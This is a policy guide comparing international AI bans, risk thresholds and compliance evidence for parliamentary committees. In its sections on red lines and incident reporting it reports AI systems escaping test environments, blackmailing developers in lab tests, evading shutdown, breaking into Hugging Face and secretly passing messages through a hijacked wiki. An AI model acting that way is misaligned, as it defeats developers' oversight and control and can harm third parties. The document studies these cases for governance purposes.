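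Nobody yet knows how effective the safeguards must be. According to the regulation's introductory notes, they should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, but the notes set no numerical threshold. A filter that stops 99.9% of a million prohibited requests lets 1,000 through, and a regulator would have to decide whether that is adequate. The Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). A parliamentary committee could submit its own view before then.

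### Texts with few bans or none

According to paragraph 26 of UNESCO's recommendation, AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The paragraph defines neither term and lists no exceptions, so it may cover more systems than the EU ban does. But the recommendation is only advice, and a government's decision to adopt it is weak evidence that the government follows it. IPS's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that UNESCO's members include states known to use AI for mass surveillance.

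The recommendation also advises that a human make the final decision when the effects are hard to reverse or lives are at stake. Paragraph 36 adds that people should not hand life-and-death decisions to AI "as a rule". That phrase leaves room for exceptions, which UNESCO did not list.

The OECD principles do not ban any practice, but they call for respect for human rights, including privacy and non-discrimination. A committee can therefore ask how the government protects people from unfair scoring, though it cannot accuse the government of breaking an OECD ban.

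Article 16(4) of the Council of Europe convention requires each state to assess whether it needs a ban, a moratorium or other measures for uses of AI that the state itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A state that makes this assessment and bans nothing has still complied. Once the convention is in force, a parliamentary committee can ask to see the assessment, including which uses officials considered and why they rejected a ban.

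South Korea's AI Basic Act also has no list of forbidden practices. It requires companies that provide "high-impact" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public service, to manage the risks, be able to explain the results and arrange human supervision.

China's framework lists risks and countermeasures instead of bans. The risks include using AI to label people by behaviour and social status and then discriminate against them. AI could also make it much easier for non-experts to obtain nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and the framework advises developers to keep sensitive data on such weapons out of their training data. It also warns that future systems might copy themselves and try to take control from humans. China's binding rules on AI are in other documents, so this column understates what Chinese law forbids.

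### Proposed red lines and the small overlap

The experts who met in London in December 2025 discussed a very different list. According to The Future Society, the red lines with notable support included:

- a ban on AI systems able to launch nuclear weapons on their own
- a ban on AI responses that help malicious actors develop weapons of mass destruction
- a ban on releasing models able to communicate with one another in hidden ways
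- a ban on releasing systems with "superhuman persuasion" abilities

Participants also regarded attempts by AI systems to copy themselves or avoid shutdown as an unacceptable risk. UN human rights chief Volker Türk also gave two behaviours as examples, escaping a test environment and blackmailing developers. Stanciuc notes that more than one laboratory has published tests in which models' behaviour resembled blackmail.

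Most of these proposals concern what a system can do or how it behaves, while most of the bans in Article 5 concern what people use a system for. A company could therefore obey all ten EU bans and still release a model able to copy itself. The Act deals with that danger outside Article 5, by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Its introductory notes list self-copying and help with weapons among these risks.

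Timing probably explains some of the difference. Social scoring and face recognition were already in use when the EU drafted its law, so legislators could describe them from experience. Many of the experts' proposals are meant to prevent harms that have not yet happened, or have happened only in tests.

Where the two lists overlap, they still differ in detail. Participants in London wanted public AI systems to be unable to generate child sexual abuse material, while the EU allows a system to have this ability if its supplier has adequate safeguards. The EU rule is the closest Article 5 comes to limiting capability.

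Political surveillance is another partial match. The experts discussed a ban on using AI to monitor people because of their beliefs. The EU forbids inferring someone's politics from biometric data such as their face, but this ban, in point (g), does not cover software that infers them from social media posts. The experts would also stop AI from deciding criminal sentences, while the EU treats AI that assists judges as high-risk but does not ban it.

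### Limits that follow from older treaties

Some of the proposed red lines partly repeat existing law. The Biological Weapons Convention bans its member states from developing biological weapons and requires them to prevent anyone on their territory from doing so. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids states from helping anyone, in any way, to make chemical weapons, and requires them to make such conduct a crime. Although neither treaty mentions AI, both apply regardless of the tools used to make a weapon.

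The Future Society reports that several participants in London would rather build on these treaties than negotiate new ones that might be weaker. They suggested using court cases and official interpretations to apply the existing bans to AI. This could be quicker than a new treaty, but it depends on a court with jurisdiction and judges willing to extend the text to AI.

The treaties also leave gaps. Suppose a company publishes a model that could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, but the company doesn't intend this and nobody has tried it. No one has developed a weapon, so the company has probably broken no law based on either treaty. The state's duty under the Biological Weapons Convention to prevent such weapons may be a good reason to regulate the model, but the convention doesn't specify how capable a model must be before the state has to act. It also has no inspectors, unlike the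 Chemical Weapons Convention.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts the spread of nuclear weapons but does not regulate how the states that have them decide to launch them. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement was political and covered only two of the nine nuclear-armed states.

Human rights treaties apply to more everyday uses of AI. They protect privacy, equality before the law and the right to a fair trial, whatever technology a government uses. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a government system that flagged people for possible welfare fraud, because it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The EU's ban on social scoring took effect five years later.

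Human rights law rarely bans anything outright. A government can usually interfere with privacy if it has a legal basis and the interference is necessary and proportionate, so a court has to weigh each case. Human rights treaties bind states and apply to companies mostly through national law. They also have no rule on how an AI system may behave, so a model could copy itself in a laboratory without violating anyone's rights.

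### Social scoring under six standards

An invented example shows why the wording matters. A city's welfare office is choosing between two designs for the AI system it uses to give everyone who receives benefits a fraud score from 0 to 100.

The broad design uses two years of data about people's social media activity, internet connections and spouses' nationality. The office suspends payments to anyone who scores above 80. The narrow design compares the income people declare with their tax records. A high score only prompts an official to check the case and ask the person for an explanation before deciding anything.

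Three conditions must all be met for the EU ban on social scoring to apply, according to *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. Someone must sell or use the system. The system must evaluate people over a period of time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. And the resulting score must lead to worse treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate, or that occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from.

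The broad design meets all three conditions. The Commission's guidelines give a very similar example, in which a welfare agency estimates fraud risk from a spouse's nationality and social media use. The office could not avoid the ban by having an official sign each suspension, because the ban still applies if the score plays a significant part in the decision. Buying the scores from a private company would not avoid it either.

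The narrow design is probably lawful, because it uses relevant data for a specific purpose and people have a chance to explain themselves, but it would probably still count as a high-risk system.

| Standard | Broad design | Narrow design |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Forbidden | Probably allowed, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |
| UNESCO recommendation | Discouraged | Unclear, because the text does not define social scoring |
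| OECD principles | No ban, but hard to reconcile with privacy and fairness | No ban |
| Council of Europe convention | Each state decides, once the convention is in force | Each state decides, once the convention is in force |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No ban; probably high-impact duties | No ban; probably high-impact duties |
| China's framework | Discouraged if the labelling is discriminatory | Probably outside the warning |

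Small changes to the facts can change whether the EU ban applies. It would not normally cover a single rating based on data from one isolated setting. It also doesn't protect companies, so it would not apply to an office that scored building firms instead of people.

If a minister says that the country has no social scoring, a committee should therefore ask what data particular systems use, over what period, and what happens to people with bad scores. Members in EU countries cannot rely on past cases to work out what the ban covers, because FPF found no announced enforcement of it, although the rules for enforcing it had applied since August 2025.

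### Common errors

People often match words without checking their scope. In 2021 the South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reported that UNESCO's text "bans" social scoring, but the text only advises against it. A reader who relied on the article might record social scoring as "forbidden" by both UNESCO and the EU and conclude that the two agree.

A ban's scope also includes where it applies. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, complains in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that companies can still export AI systems that are illegal in the EU. A European firm might therefore sell social scoring software to a non-EU government without breaching Article 5. Members who want to know whether their country contributes to such practices abroad should ask about export controls.

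Politicians sometimes leave out the exceptions. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the 2026 amendment through the European Parliament, said it had secured "an outright ban on AI nudification apps", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. That is fair for an app whose purpose is to undress people, but it would mislead anyone asking about a general image generator, which remains legal if its safeguards are adequate. A clerk can reduce the risk of misleading readers by copying the exceptions into a note beneath the table.

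The most serious error is to read "silent" in the table as "permitted". South Korea's AI Basic Act contains no ban on nudification, but the country's criminal law punishes people who make sexual deepfakes of others without consent. No text in the table forbids an AI system to escape from its test environment. Yet Stanciuc reports that, after OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face, the attorneys general of 15 US states demanded that evidence be preserved. Where a cell is marked "silent", the committee should next ask which criminal, data protection or human rights law already applies.

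## Comparing risk thresholds, with a worked example

The bans in Article 5 of the EU AI Act apply to AI systems of any size. Many other duties on developers of advanced AI apply only once a model passes a threshold. Legislators and companies base these thresholds on the computation used to train a model, on what it can do, or on how much harm it might cause. The same model can be above the threshold in one law and below it in another. Passing a threshold rarely means that anyone has to stop developing or deploying the model.

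### Estimating training compute

A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, and outsiders can check the figure against company records. California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to consider both features each year when it recommends whether to update the law's definitions, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

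Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) give a formula that works for many large language models:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and parts of words it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the model.

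Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, a 1 followed by 25 zeros. California, New York, Illinois and South Korea use 10²⁶, ten times as much. The model is therefore well above the EU threshold but used less than a fifth of the computation needed to reach the others.

The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%. The true figure for this model could be anywhere from about 1.3 × 10²⁵ to 2.3 × 10²⁵, and the result is the same across that range. But if a company reported 0.9 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be above or below the EU threshold.

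The guidelines also allow an estimate based on hardware, which can serve as a cross-check:

training compute in FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

In one of its examples, the Commission assumes that a common type of AI chip can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second but achieves half that in practice. At that rate, 10,000 chips would need about 42 days to train the 200-billion-parameter model. If the company's records showed the chips working on it for six months, an expert adviser would want to know what the rest of the computation was for.

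The formula with 6 is only for "dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. If the example model used 20 billion of its 200 billion parameters per token, its training compute would be about 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the EU threshold. Anyone who checks a company's arithmetic needs to know which of the two parameter counts the company used.

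### The triggers in five laws

The table shows the compute triggers and revenue tests as of early December 2026.

| Law | Compute trigger | Revenue test | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Duties apply to new models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | More than $500 million a year for the main duties | In force since 1 January 2026 |
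| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | The same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | The same | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶ | None for this duty | In force since 22 January 2026, with a grace period |

In the EU, a model that passes the threshold is presumed to be among the most advanced and to pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and may contest the presumption. If the Commission rejects the argument, the developer has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Developers that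 break these rules face fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The three American states use almost identical definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely mirroring the other two. In all three states, the revenue test combines the revenue of the developer and its affiliates for the previous calendar year. A start-up that raised $3 billion from investors but had $100 million in revenue would not count as a "large frontier developer", even if it trained one of the world's most capable models. In California it would still have to publish basic information about the model and report critical safety incidents, but it would not have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk.

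According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), South Korea requires a provider to send the science ministry the results of its risk assessments if its system reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, uses cutting-edge technology and is likely to have a broad, significant impact on fundamental rights. The revenue figures in the Korean rules determine whether a foreign company needs a representative in the country. The government has also promised that for at least a year it will investigate or fine companies only in exceptional cases.

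If the developer increased the example model's training data from 15 trillion to 90 trillion tokens, total training compute would rise to 1.08 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model would then exceed the compute trigger in all five laws.

Two authorities could still count the same training differently. The Commission's guidelines count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, which is training data written by another AI model. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. SB 53 covers the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but has no express rule on synthetic data. Suppose a company uses 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate the data. The total under the EU method is 1.1 × 10²⁶, but in California the company could argue that only the 9 × 10²⁵ counts, which is below the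 trigger.

### Why compute is becoming a weaker guide

The 10²⁶ figure goes back to an executive order on AI that President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The EU's lower figure also dates from 2023. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to exceed the EU figure within months. The threshold, meant for the most advanced models, would then also cover many ordinary ones.

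The Commission is legally required to adjust the threshold when technology requires it. A review was among its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had asked for one.

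Raising the threshold would exempt ordinary models, but also more dangerous ones as training becomes more efficient. Suppose that each year better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability. A developer could then match the example model after one year with 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just below the present EU threshold, and after four years with about 0.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If the EU had meanwhile raised its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, even the original model would be exempt unless the Commission designated it.

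Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. Under the Commission's guidelines, the compute used to train the large model does not count towards the small model's total. A small model may therefore gain some of a large model's abilities while staying far below the threshold.

Computation after release is a separate problem because many models give better answers when they have more time to work through a question, or when a user runs them repeatedly and keeps the best result. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of finding a way into a computer network on each independent attempt. After 50 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 92%. The extra computation happens during use, so it doesn't change the model's training total. Repetition helps most where success is easy to recognise, as it usually is in hacking.

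Despite these weaknesses, the measure is still an easy way to decide which developers should have to answer further questions, provided that an authority can add models it misses. The EU has that power. California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. The state's legislators acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller developers' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

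### Capability thresholds and who sets them

More efficient training doesn't weaken a capability threshold, because the threshold depends on what a model can do, however little computation produced it. But none of the five laws specifies a level of biological or cyber capability at which a developer must stop. California requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities, but lets them choose the levels. New York and Illinois have similar rules.

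These laws give legal force to the companies' own choices, which the Seoul promise to set thresholds did not. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The developer may change the framework, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. It could in principle loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change several weeks later, although it would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment at release.

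OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic define their levels differently. The table gives the date of each framework version it summarises, because companies revise these documents and a committee needs the version that applied when a model was released.

| Developer and version | Biological risk that requires stronger safeguards | Cyber risk that requires stronger safeguards | When work or release must stop |
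|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help that enables people with basic relevant training to create a known biological or chemical threat | Automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or removing other obstacles to large-scale attacks | Development stops at a higher, "critical" level until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Enough help to people with low or medium resources to add severe expected harm | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | No general release until the company accepts a written case that the risk is acceptable |
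| Anthropic, February 2026 | Significant help to people with a basic technical background in making and using weapons with catastrophic potential | No formal threshold of this kind | A conditional promise to delay, which replaced an earlier and firmer promise to pause |

A model that guides a biology graduate through making a known pathogen would probably cross OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds. Whether it crossed Google DeepMind's would also depend on how many people might try and how much harm would follow. That test is closer to what the public cares about, but harder for an outsider to check. The companies differ more on cyber risk, because Anthropic has no threshold for it. A committee could ask OpenAI and Google DeepMind whether a model had crossed theirs, but would have to ask Anthropic how it decides without one.

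The baseline for comparison also matters. OpenAI measures the help a model gives against the tools available in 2021. Suppose that five successive models each raise novices' success rate at a dangerous task by 5 percentage points. The success rate with the fifth model is only 5 points higher than with its predecessor, but 25 points above the 2021 baseline. California's law has a similar safeguard. Developers can disregard the risk from information that is already public in much the same form, but not if the only other source is another AI model.

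OpenAI's framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The company must first confirm that the risk has changed and say publicly that it is making the adjustment. Companies, like countries, are racing each other, so a threshold that looks fixed may depend on what competitors do.

Measurement would still be difficult even if the thresholds were better worded. Suppose that in a trial, 4 of 20 novices complete a laboratory task without AI and 9 of 20 complete it with AI. The success rate more than doubles, from 20% to 45%, but with groups this small, a gap at least that large would occur about 18% of the time even if the model made no difference. Calling the result inconclusive, as a company might, would be as reasonable as calling it a warning, as a critic might. The framework should specify in advance which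 interpretation prevails.

According to The Future Society, participants in the London expert meeting also thought that any cut-off for AI systems that help to improve other AI systems will seem arbitrary, because this kind of progress is continuous. They suggested automatic restrictions at particular capability milestones, but did not define the milestones.

### The EU code's risk tiers

Developers of models with systemic risk can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Its safety chapter requires signatories to examine four risks in every case: loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

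For each of these risks, the developer defines tiers of danger. The tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, although the developer may also use estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. The developer then decides which tiers are acceptable, allows a safety margin, and justifies its decision. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must reduce it or hold back the model.

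The code does not set the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable risk tiers. Suppose developer A considers a model's risk unacceptable if the model gives real help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon, while developer B does so only if it gives real help to a trained biologist. If a model helps only novices, A would find it unacceptable until A added safeguards, while B might release it as it is. Both could have followed the steps in the code, although the Commission might find B's justification inadequate.

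The real check on these developers is therefore their supervisor, the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission says the office can demand information, run its own evaluations, and require a company to add safeguards or withdraw a model. For companies that have signed the code, the office will focus on whether they follow it. Companies that have not signed must show that they comply in other ways, such as by comparing their measures with those in the code, and can expect more requests for information.

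Leaving the tiers to developers at first makes sense because they know their models best, and a number fixed in 2025 might already be wrong. But this means a company with a commercial interest in releasing a model also proposes the standard for judging it. Members of the European Parliament could ask the AI Office how many proposed tiers it has rejected, and whether it applies an unpublished minimum of its own.

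### Harm thresholds in the American states

A harm threshold is the easiest kind for the public to understand, because it counts deaths, injuries or money. California, New York and Illinois use one to define "catastrophic risk". In all three states it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident:

- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
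- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property

The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or in what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

Several older or unsuccessful versions of these laws are still easy to find. The version of New York's law described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) had a threshold of 100 deaths and applied to developers that had spent at least $100 million on computation. The governor signed an amendment replacing that text on 27 March 2026 (BillSponsor, *New York Senate Bill 8828*, 2026), but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues,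 2026) still gave the old figures in July. An analysis by the California Assembly describes an earlier draft of SB 53 that also set the threshold at 100 people. In Illinois, the figure of 100 appears in a separate bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*.

Now suppose an AI agent running on a frontier model escapes its developer's control and disrupts several hospitals. Sixty people die, nobody else is seriously injured, and the damage to property is $400 million.

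| Text | Status in early December 2026 | People | Property | Is the incident large enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes, because of the deaths |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Takes effect in January 2027 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes, because of the deaths |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect in January 2027 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes, because of the deaths |
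| New York, RAISE Act before the amendment | Replaced | 100 or more | $1 billion | No |
| California, earlier draft of SB 53 | Replaced before enactment | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | No |
| Illinois, SB 3444 | Separate bill | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | No |

A committee that used an outdated summary would reach the wrong answer for New York. It could also go wrong by counting only deaths. If another 45 people had been seriously injured, the total of 105 would exceed even the higher thresholds in the Californian draft and the separate Illinois bill.

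Small changes in the facts can take the incident outside the current definition. If 20 people died in each of three unrelated attacks, no single incident would have harmed more than 50. If a medical chatbot recommended wrong doses and 60 patients died, the death toll would be high enough, but the conduct would probably not fit any category. A cyberattack in which a criminal directed the model at every step might not qualify either, because it would have had human oversight.

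The kind of loss also matters. Suppose the hospital attack had killed nobody but had cut the market value of the company that owned the hospitals by $700 million. With the $400 million in property damage, the losses would total $1.1 billion. But California's and New York's laws expressly exclude losses in the value of shares, so the total in those states would remain $400 million, well short of the threshold.

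These figures mainly determine which dangers developers must assess and report. They don't mark a level of harm that the states accept, and an accident that kills 40 people can still break other laws. A smaller event may be reportable too. In California, if a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person is injured as a result, that is a "critical safety incident" that the developer must report within 15 days. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours.

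In the EU, a single death that results directly or indirectly from a general-purpose model is enough to count as a serious incident. The AI Office also counts serious security breaches, including a model copying its own parameters out of the company's systems. The hospital attack would therefore have become reportable in the EU long before the death toll reached 50.

### Why AI has no equivalent of the nuclear and aviation limits

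The American definitions give a number for the severity of harm but none for its probability. A developer must consider a "foreseeable and material risk", but the laws do not specify whether a chance of one in 1,000, or one in a million, is material.

Other industries express risk thresholds as probabilities. The US nuclear regulator's benchmark is no more than one accident that seriously damages the core per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. If 400 reactors only just met that benchmark, such an accident would happen about once every 25 years. US and European aviation authorities require any failure likely to destroy an airliner to have a chance of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour.

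Engineers can work with such limits because reactors and aircraft have fixed designs, and many of their parts have known failure rates. Engineers also have natural units of exposure, the reactor-year and the flight hour, but AI has no obvious equivalent. Suppose a company promised that each request to its model had at most a one-in-a-trillion chance of leading to a disaster. With a billion requests a day, the chance of at least one disaster in a year could be about 31%. A limit per year would be more informative, but meeting it would depend on how many people used the model.

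Testing can't easily confirm such small probabilities. A laboratory needs about 3 million independent tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million, and about 3 trillion to show that it is below one in a trillion. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and people who want to cause harm will look for requests that the testers did not think of. Aviation's one-in-a-billion limit covers failures of the aircraft but not deliberate attacks, which fall under separate security rules.

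Researchers have tried to estimate AI risks in a similar way. In 2024 Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that companies use risk estimates to help choose their capability thresholds, but rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model. They thought the estimates were too unreliable to be the direct basis for that decision.

In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit organisation, published nine quantitative models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They divided each attack into steps and asked experts how a model's score on hacking tests would affect the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, the chance of success and the damage. A simulation then combined the answers and their uncertainty. A much simpler version with invented numbers shows the principle:

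expected damage a year = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Without AI, 100 groups might each attempt two attacks a year, with a 5% chance of success and $10 million in damage per successful attack. The expected damage would be $100 million a year. If AI raised the number of groups to 120, the attempts per group to three and the chance of success to 8%, the expected damage would rise to $288 million. The calculation shows which assumptions matter most, even if nobody trusts the total. If the chance of success stayed at 5%, AI would still raise the expected damage to $180 million, so in this example a committee should look as closely at the number of groups and how often they attack as at how much AI improves their chance of success.

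SaferAI's estimates depend heavily on judgement, and some came from language models used in place of human experts. Cyberattacks are common enough for researchers to compare predictions with later events, but there is no such record for an AI-assisted pandemic. The method is therefore least reliable for some of the harms governments most want to prevent.

Some researchers would therefore rely less on prediction. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* describes a guide, produced with support from the Canadian AI institute Mila, that recommends making society more resilient by reducing vulnerabilities, limiting the spread of harm and keeping the ability to adapt. In the hospital example, a health ministry could require every hospital to be able to treat emergency patients for three days without its computer network. An inspector could check this with a drill, without needing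 to know whether the yearly chance of an attack was 1% or 20%.

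## Gathering evidence and reaching a finding on compliance

An inspector can watch a hospital drill. Most AI commitments offer nothing so easy to observe, so a committee has to decide what would count as proof before it starts asking questions. It helps to take one commitment at a time and follow the same six steps:

1. State the commitment in the words of the text, with the paragraph number and the date of the version.
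2. Name the duty-holder, meaning the government, public body or company that has to keep the commitment.
3. Write down what evidence would show a breach.
4. Request that evidence from the duty-holder and from at least one other source.
5. Test what arrives.
6. Report a finding that names the standard.

The third step is easy to skip. A committee that asks a ministry for "information about its AI safeguards" will receive whatever the ministry chooses to send. If members have agreed in advance that using a system without a risk assessment is a breach, they will ask for a list of systems with the date of each assessment, and any missing assessment will be obvious.

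### Four possible findings

UNESCO's member states had until 24 November 2022 to submit the AI recommendation to their competent authorities. This duty is simple enough to illustrate all four findings a committee might reach.

| Finding | Grounds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Met | The standard applied, and reliable evidence shows that the duty-holder did what it required | The ministry produces a letter from October 2022 that submitted the text to the cabinet |
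| Not met | The standard applied, and reliable evidence shows that the duty-holder did not do what it required | The only such letter dates from March 2023 |
| Cannot be determined | Evidence is missing or contradictory, the wording is too vague to test, or it is unclear whether the standard applies | The ministry says it submitted the text but has no record of doing so |
| No standard applies | At the time, no commitment covered both the duty-holder and the conduct | The country was outside UNESCO when the duty arose, as the United States was |

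A committee that reaches a finding of "cannot be determined" should state the reason, because each reason calls for a different response. If a record is missing, the committee can ask another body for a copy. If the wording is vague, it can ask the government what it understood the promise to mean. If lawyers disagree about whether a law applies, a court may have to decide, or parliament can amend the law. If the duty-holder has the evidence but refuses to hand it over, the committee should say so in its report, or readers may take the finding as an acquittal.

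A finding that "no standard applies" means the committee could not identify a commitment that the conduct broke. The conduct may still have been dangerous, in which case the finding may be the best argument for a new law.

To test a document, members need to know who wrote it, when, and whether records from the time support it. They can also check a sample, which the ministry should not choose. Suppose a ministry says it has assessed all 200 of its AI systems but missed 20. If the committee picks 20 systems at random and asks for their assessments, it has about an 89% chance of finding that at least one is missing.

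A committee doesn't have to prove a breach beyond reasonable doubt, because it is not a court. It can ask whether a breach is more likely than not, as long as its report states this test. It should also show the duty-holder its draft criticisms before publication, since a single date missing from the evidence can reverse a finding.

### What the international reporting tools supply

Some evidence may already exist, because governments and companies report on AI to several international bodies. These reports do not automatically go to national parliaments, so a committee has to ask for them.

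| Tool | Who writes it | How often | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD.AI Index | The OECD | The OECD recommendation sets no interval | The OECD |
| Hiroshima AI reporting framework | Developers that choose to take part | Yearly updates expected | Nobody verifies the answers; the OECD publishes them |
| UNESCO readiness assessment | A national team working with UNESCO | No fixed interval | UNESCO, together with national experts |
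| UNESCO periodic report | The government | Every four years | UNESCO compiles the answers but does not audit them |
| Report under the Council of Europe convention | The government, or the EU for itself | Within two years of joining, then periodically | A conference of the parties to the convention |

The OECD.AI Index uses indicators to compare how far countries have put the OECD principles into practice. A committee can use it to see where its country lags, but not to check whether a particular body kept a particular promise. A country could score well on research funding and AI skills even if its welfare agency refused to explain automated decisions.

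Under the Hiroshima framework, developers answer a questionnaire on how they identify risks, secure their models and handle incidents. The answers are public, so a committee can question a company about them at a hearing. However, participation is voluntary, and the framework has no penalty for false answers.

UNESCO's readiness assessments cover a country's laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. They measure preparation rather than compliance, and a well-prepared government may still use AI for mass surveillance. Governments' periodic reports to UNESCO are more useful to a committee because they describe what the government has done, but in them the government is assessing its own conduct. Committee members can ask for the draft before it goes to UNESCO and compare it with what ministers have told parliament.

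No reports exist yet under the Council of Europe convention, because it is not in force. Once it is, each party will have to report on how it applies the convention to public authorities and private companies. The other parties will discuss the report, although governments may be reluctant to criticise one another. The convention also requires each party to have an independent oversight body. That body is likely to be a more useful witness for a parliamentary committee.

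The OECD also runs a monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classes the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face as an incident and explains why. But an AI system generated that explanation, and the OECD warns readers not to present entries as its official view. The monitor is useful for finding events to investigate, but a committee should not cite its entries as OECD rulings.

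### What companies report about themselves

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, contains the most detailed reporting rules for companies. It asks developers of the most advanced models for three kinds of document.

The first is a safety framework, which describes how the company assesses and reduces risk. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why, so a committee can see whether a company relaxed a limit shortly before a release. The framework must also include the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. Members can ask what the company will have ready by that date.

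A model report then applies the framework to one model. It must justify the decision to go ahead with the model and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge more than a summary score. A company must normally update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months.

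Parliaments see much less than this. The full reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, which must keep trade secrets confidential. Companies publish summaries only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. A national committee can still ask the AI Office how many reports it received, how many arrived late and how many it sent back.

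Incident notices are the third source. The deadline for a first report runs from the moment the company learns that its model was involved:

| What happened | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

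A 2026 case shows that the existence of an incident report may prove little about compliance. Outside researchers found that OpenAI's agents had taken over a disused German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says that the European Commission confirmed it had received a report but refused to say when. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as the AI Act requires. OpenAI had publicly confirmed the incident on 5 September, by which time its leadership had known about it for weeks.

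It is also unclear which deadline applied, because no one has demonstrated measurable harm. A model that behaves in ways nobody intended but causes no damage fits none of the table's four rows.

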